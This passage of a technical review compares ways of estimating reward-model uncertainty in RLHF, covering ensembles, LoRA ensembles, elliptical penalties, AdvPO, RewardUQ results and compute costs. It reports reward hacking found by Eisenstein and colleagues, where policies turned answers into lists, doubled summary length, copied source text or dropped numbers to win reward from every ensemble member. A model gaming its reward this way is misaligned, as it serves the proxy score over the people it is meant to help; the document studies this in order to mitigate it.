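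With PPO, taking the minimum reward across the ensemble or penalizing variance among its members reduced overoptimization, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. The ensemble therefore did more than slow the policy's movement away from its starting point. Four members worked about as well as five in most cases, and three did noticeably worse.

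Eisenstein and colleagues tested larger models on human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. They scored the resulting policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

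They trained policies with several KL coefficients. The table shows each method's highest average score across these coefficients, which is a fair comparison because every method is judged at its best point. "SD" means the method subtracts one standard deviation from the mean.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | Fine-tuning ensemble, mean − SD | Pretraining ensemble, mean | Pretraining ensemble, mean − SD |
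|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.36 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.17 | 2.37 | 2.40 |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.65 | 2.69 |

Averaging helped in every row, by up to 0.64 points. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean never raised the score by as much as 0.1, and often lowered it. Best-of-n gave a similar result. With 64 candidate summaries and 3-billion-parameter reward models, the response chosen by a single model beat an ordinary response 85.3% of the time. Using the mean of a pretraining ensemble raised this to 90.0%, and using the mean minus the standard deviation gave 89.5%.

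Most of the benefit in these experiments came from a more accurate score, and little came from penalizing disagreement among the ensemble's models. An elliptical uncertainty penalty leaves the score as noisy as before, so a developer who replaces an ensemble with a single model and an elliptical penalty loses the accuracy gained by averaging the ensemble's scores.

Pessimism seems to matter more when the reward models are weak. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, optimizing the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization when the proxy reward models had 44 million parameters and the labels were noisy. In the table, the standard-deviation penalty helped a fine-tuning ensemble only at the smallest size. Eisenstein and colleagues did not tune the penalty's coefficient, so a smaller one might have helped the larger models too.

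### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several kinds of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained for helpfulness began to write about half of their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the preference data had that format. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize.

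They explain this by noting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way. They recommend methods that explicitly measure distance from the preference data.

Elliptical uncertainty doesn't depend on whether several reward models agree. It could therefore flag a summary twice as long as those in the data even if every reward model scored it highly, provided the summary's embedding points in a direction the data covers poorly.

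The lists would be harder to catch. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their helpfulness reward models on about 22,000 comparisons, which, with two responses each and 8% of responses being lists, would include roughly 3,500 lists. With that many examples, a per-response penalty would probably be small for a list. AdvPO could detect the change in how often the policy wrote lists, because its penalty depends on the policy's average embedding, but the penalty would be small in a direction with so much data. Zhang and colleagues did not track lists or length, so neither prediction has been tested on their method.

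Reward estimates built on a single embedding also share that embedding's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that uncertainty sets like those of Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues account for the limited number of comparisons, but not for what the model failed to learn in pretraining. Their best-of-64 results on TL;DR suggest how much this could matter. A 3-billion-parameter reward model gave its own chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, while models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63 and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Rescoring with models that shared its pretraining therefore exposed slightly less than half of the 0.53-point gap. The rest depends on the pretraining run, and a formula that takes one model's embedding as given cannot measure it directly.

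A pretraining ensemble can detect some of these errors, but it missed the lists and the long summaries. The two methods fail in partly different cases, so combining them might outperform either alone. A combined method could compute elliptical uncertainty for each ensemble member or apply an elliptical penalty to the ensemble's mean score.

### LoRA ensembles

The members of a LoRA ensemble share one copy of the language model and differ only in their small trained corrections. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary LoRA members were too similar to give good uncertainty estimates, so they added a diversity term to the training loss. They stack one of the two thin matrices from each member's correction, and the term increases the sum of the stack's singular values relative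 to its overall size. If the members were identical, the stack would have few independent directions and this relative sum would be small.

The policy's reward is

r̄ − β₂ (u − ū),

where u is the standard deviation of the members' scores and ū is its average over the responses seen so far. Subtracting ū keeps the average reward roughly unchanged. This is a simpler solution to the scaling problem than Zhang and colleagues' ratio of means, and it doesn't depend on the zero point of the scores.

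The diverse ensemble, with five members based on Llama2-7B, predicted 72.0% of human preferences correctly, compared with 71.0% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 68.5% for a single fully fine-tuned model. Its reported calibration error was also the lowest, at 0.485, compared with 0.496 for the LoRA ensemble and 0.515 for the single model. But errors this large suggest a problem with the measure, because a model that was right 70% of the time and always reported 50% confidence would have a calibration error of only 0.2.

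Zhai and colleagues then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model and four random seeds. Optimizing the ensemble's mean led to clear overoptimization, and adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated it. This is stronger evidence for pessimism than that of Eisenstein and colleagues, though the reward model had only about 350 million parameters. The full method also beat standard RLHF on gold reward in summarization and in question answering with Llama2-7B. The standard RLHF baseline used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the better score.

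They acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative about good responses that differ only slightly from the training data. Elliptical penalties carry the same risk.

### One 7B model against ensembles

Zhang and colleagues compared elliptical uncertainty with ensembles in two ways. They first tested which method better detects errors during PPO. They computed elliptical uncertainty from one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model and compared it with the disagreement within each of two ensembles, one of three 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models and the other of three 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models.

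The elliptical uncertainty followed the gap between gold and proxy rewards more closely than the 3B ensemble's disagreement did. On TL;DR, that disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap, even when the ensemble was increased to five models. Zhang and colleagues included the 7B ensemble "for completeness" and drew no conclusion about which of the two 7B methods was better.

The 3B ensemble was at a disadvantage in this test. The experiment appears to have measured errors in the 7B proxy's scores, so the 3B models had to predict the errors of a larger model outside the ensemble. An ensemble should be better at detecting errors in its own average score.

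The second comparison used policies trained on human preferences and the same combination of GPT-4 and human judges as the other tests. The table shows wins and losses for the elliptical method, with p-values from the same two-sided sign test as before. The three-model 3B ensemble and the five-member LoRA ensemble used per-response penalties.

| Comparison | HH: wins–losses | p | TL;DR: wins–losses | p |
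|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response elliptical penalty vs 3B ensemble | 79–62 | 0.18 | 64–26 | <0.001 |
| AdvPO vs 3B ensemble | 86–61 | 0.048 | 77–20 | <0.001 |
| AdvPO vs LoRA ensemble | 131–38 | <0.001 | 84–16 | <0.001 |

(The published percentages for the first TL;DR comparison add up to 98, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

The per-response elliptical penalty is the closest match to the 3B ensemble, because neither uses reference responses. Its advantage over the ensemble is large on TL;DR and within noise on HH. But the two policies also optimized different rewards, one the score of a 7B model and the other the average score of three 3B models built on a different base model. Zhang and colleagues wanted to match the total number of parameters, which is a sensible way to compare methods under a fixed memory budget. The comparison doesn't show whether the elliptical penalty measures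 uncertainty better, because a more accurate 7B reward model could have produced the same wins.

Results against AdvPO suggest that the ensembles did not work well. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the ensembles directly with unpenalized PPO, but they compared AdvPO with both ensembles and with PPO. Excluding ties, PPO won 19% of its comparisons with AdvPO on TL;DR, the 3B ensemble won 21% and the LoRA ensemble won 16%. On HH, the figures were 39%, 41% and 22%. By this indirect measure, the 3B ensemble was no better than unpenalized PPO, and the LoRA ensemble was considerably worse on HH.

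This conflicts with the gains that Coste and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues reported. Ensembles may be less useful on these datasets, or the penalty coefficients may have been poorly chosen. In either case, beating these ensembles is weak evidence that the elliptical penalty would beat a good one. A cleaner experiment would train every policy on the average score of three 7B reward models and vary only the penalty, with one run using the models' disagreement and another using elliptical uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues used their 7B ensemble only for detection.

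### Comparing uncertainty estimates without policy training

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, gives a more even comparison of the uncertainty estimates themselves. It tested four methods:

- the Bayesian linear head, which gives an elliptical uncertainty based on embedding differences;
- 20 small neural networks, or MLP heads, that all read the embedding of one frozen language model;
- eight LoRA members;
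- dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the final layer 20 times and measures how much an implicit reward from a DPO-trained model varies.

The experiments used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and RewardBench for testing. The base models were general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork models with up to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The LoRA and dropout tests only went up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they required.

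Each method gives every response an interval of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If w is the share of correct predictions, CT the share that are confident and correct, and CF the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

Suppose a method is right on 80% of pairs. It is confident and correct on 50% of all pairs, and confident but wrong on 5%. Its score is 0.50/0.84 − 0.05/0.36, or about 0.46. If it were confident about every pair, its score would fall to 0.80/0.84 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.40.

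The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP heads beat it on the UltraFeedback dataset. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. With general-purpose Qwen3 models, the Bayesian and MLP heads, which use a frozen embedding, did worse than LoRA and dropout, which can adapt the representation. Both types of head improved considerably with Skywork models.

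The Skywork results are more relevant to elliptical penalties because Zhang and colleagues also took their embeddings from a model already trained on preferences. The results support using the final layer of a finished reward model, and they are evidence against attaching a Bayesian head to an ordinary language model to save training.

The methods did not differ clearly in calibration. Across all settings, predicted preference probabilities were typically off by less than 0.10 and the bounds by less than 0.04. The bound error rose sharply for MLP heads on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model, an exception that *RewardUQ* attributes to overfitting.

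The ranking score may understate how useful all of these methods are for comparing two answers to the same prompt. Suppose each answer's reward has a standard deviation of 2, mostly from the shared prompt, while the difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.3. A difference of 1 is then more than three standard deviations from zero. Yet the two rewards' intervals would overlap even if each extended only half a standard deviation either way, the width *RewardUQ* used for the Bayesian head. Scoring confidence from the uncertainty about the difference would avoid this.

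*RewardUQ* trained no policies and tested only on a fixed benchmark, so its results can't show which method remains reliable when a policy is optimized toward responses with high reward and low measured uncertainty.

### Many heads on one backbone

An ensemble of heads on a shared network (the backbone) is the closest alternative to elliptical uncertainty. Both methods use a single embedding and add very little computation. For linear heads, they are mathematically related.

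Suppose, as in the Bayesian version of the formula, that people gave each response a numerical rating t. Train each head on the ratings plus fresh random noise with standard deviation s, and add a penalty λ‖φ − φ₀‖² that pulls the head towards its own random starting point φ₀, whose entries have variance s²/λ. If ε is the added noise, the trained head is

φ = M⁻¹ ( Σ e(t + ε) + λφ₀ ).

Across many such heads, the covariance matrix of φ is

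M⁻¹ ( s² Σ ee' + λs² I ) M⁻¹ = s² M⁻¹ M M⁻¹ = s² M⁻¹.

The standard deviation of these heads' scores for a response is therefore s√(e'M⁻¹e), which is the elliptical uncertainty times s. The formula gives the standard deviation of an infinitely large ensemble of these heads without training any of them.

A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of elliptical uncertainty. With five heads, the measured standard deviation is typically off by about a third, and with 20 heads by about 16%. More seriously, the differences between K linear heads span at most K − 1 directions. Five heads on an embedding of 4,096 numbers can disagree in only four directions. A response can move any distance in the other 4,092 without increasing their disagreement, whereas moving far enough in any direction increases elliptical uncertainty. For a typical response, the missing directions only add noise to the ensemble's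 estimate, but a policy under strong optimization may find directions that raise the average score without raising the disagreement.

Nonlinear heads, like the MLPs in *RewardUQ*, can represent rewards that are not linear in the embedding, which may be why they did better on UltraFeedback. Changing the backbone for each member can help further. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles of linear heads.

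Banerjee and colleagues developed a policy-training method that uses the variance of an ensemble's rewards. *RewardUQ* lists an earlier version of their work among the methods that train only linear heads on a pretrained model. They define risk as the probability that the trained policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. They assume that the learned rewards equal the true rewards plus normally distributed errors with covariance matrix Σ. If d is the change in the policy's probabilities, the estimated improvement has variance d'Σd. They prove that, for small updates, limiting d'Σd gives the lowest risk of any quadratic limit on the policy's movement.

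In a simulated choice among three actions, ignoring the variances of the reward estimates gave a 39% chance of doing worse than choosing at random. Taking them into account reduced this to 0.15%. The simulation used the true variances, which a real ensemble can only estimate. In reported experiments with language models, the variance-aware method was also more robust than existing methods.

With a linear reward head, this limit leads back to AdvPO. Let E be a matrix with one embedding per row. If the errors come only from the head, whose covariance is M⁻¹, then Σ = EM⁻¹E' and

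d'Σd = (E'd)' M⁻¹ (E'd) = g'M⁻¹g,

where g = E'd is the change in the policy's average embedding. AdvPO penalizes the square root of the same quantity when its reference responses come from the starting model. (The theorem requires Σ to have full rank, so strictly one would have to add a little independent noise to each response's reward.) This gives AdvPO's batch penalty a second justification, which doesn't involve a worst-case adversary. But the theorem covers only updates small enough that no response's probability reaches zero, and overoptimization is mainly a problem after large ones.

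Zhang and colleagues did not use a multi-head ensemble as a baseline. The most informative missing experiment would be to train some policies with a penalty from a 20-head ensemble and others with an elliptical uncertainty penalty, using the same frozen reward model and tuning both penalties equally well.

### What each method costs

The following estimates assume reward models of 7 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 512 tokens per response. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so scoring one response takes 2 × 7 billion × 512, or about 7.2 trillion operations.

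The 16.8 million entries of M⁻¹ take up 67 MB when stored as 32-bit numbers. Multiplying the matrix by an embedding takes about 34 million additions and multiplications, roughly 1/200,000 of the operations in the forward pass.

| Method | Memory for weights | Operations to score one response | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 14 GB | 7.2 trillion | 1 |
| Elliptical uncertainty | 14.07 GB | 7.2 trillion + 34 million | 1.1 |
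| 20 MLP heads | 14.04 GB | 7.2 trillion + 22 million | 1.1 |
| Five LoRA members | 14.2 GB | 36 trillion | 3.3 |
| Three 3B models | 18 GB | 9.2 trillion | 1.3 |
| Three 7B models | 42 GB | 22 trillion | 3 |
| Five 7B models | 70 GB | 36 trillion | 5 |

The training figures are multiples of the compute needed to train one 7B model for three epochs. Nearly all of the extra compute for elliptical uncertainty goes to running the trained reward model over the preference data once more to collect the embeddings. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as a forward pass, so this extra pass adds about a ninth to the compute for three epochs of training. Building M from 100,000 comparisons takes about 6.7 trillion more operations, which is less than scoring one more response.

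The MLP heads need the same extra pass. Each head in *RewardUQ* has two layers of 128 units, or about 540,000 weights for an embedding of this size, so 20 heads take up 43 MB. Twenty linear heads would need even less computation, only about 160,000 operations per response, which is far fewer than the elliptical formula needs. Elliptical uncertainty therefore has no meaningful advantage in compute or memory over a multi-head ensemble.

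LoRA saves memory but little computation. Zhai and colleagues trained 1.25% as many parameters as Llama2-7B contains, or less than 0.2 GB. But each ensemble member changes the network's internal layers, so scoring a response with five members takes five forward passes. Training takes somewhat less computation than full fine-tuning because it skips computing gradients for the frozen weights. The estimate in the table assumes this saves a third of the operations.

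Pretraining ensembles require far more compute because each member is pretrained separately. Pretraining a 7B model on one trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, more than 3,000 times as many as training a reward model for three epochs on 100,000 comparisons. A developer could get some of the same diversity by starting from existing base models made by different organizations.

Full ensembles add less to PPO's total computation than the table suggests, because scoring is a small part of it. Suppose the policy, the value network, the frozen starting model and the reward model all have 7 billion parameters. For each token, generating the response, running the starting model and scoring each take about two operations per parameter, while the updates to the policy and the value network each take about six. Scoring is then a ninth of the total. Using three reward models instead of one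 would add about 22% to the computation, and using five would add about 44%. In best-of-n, where the system only generates and scores responses, using five would triple the total.

Zhang and colleagues call ensembles impractical for large models because all the members have to stay in memory. Their computer had eight GPUs with 80 GB each, so four additional 7B reward models would have taken up about 9% of its 640 GB. Four additional 70B models would need 560 GB, which would be a serious obstacle. At their scale, training time would have been a larger burden than memory. One reward model took about a day to train and a PPO run about two days, so a five-member ensemble would have added four days before the first policy run.

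Operation counts also leave out implementation overhead. Ono and colleagues' version of AdvPO had a slowdown of about 50%, which is about the same relative increase as the estimate for adding four more 7B reward models to PPO. Elliptical uncertainty takes almost no computation, but the time saved depends on how efficiently the training code uses it.
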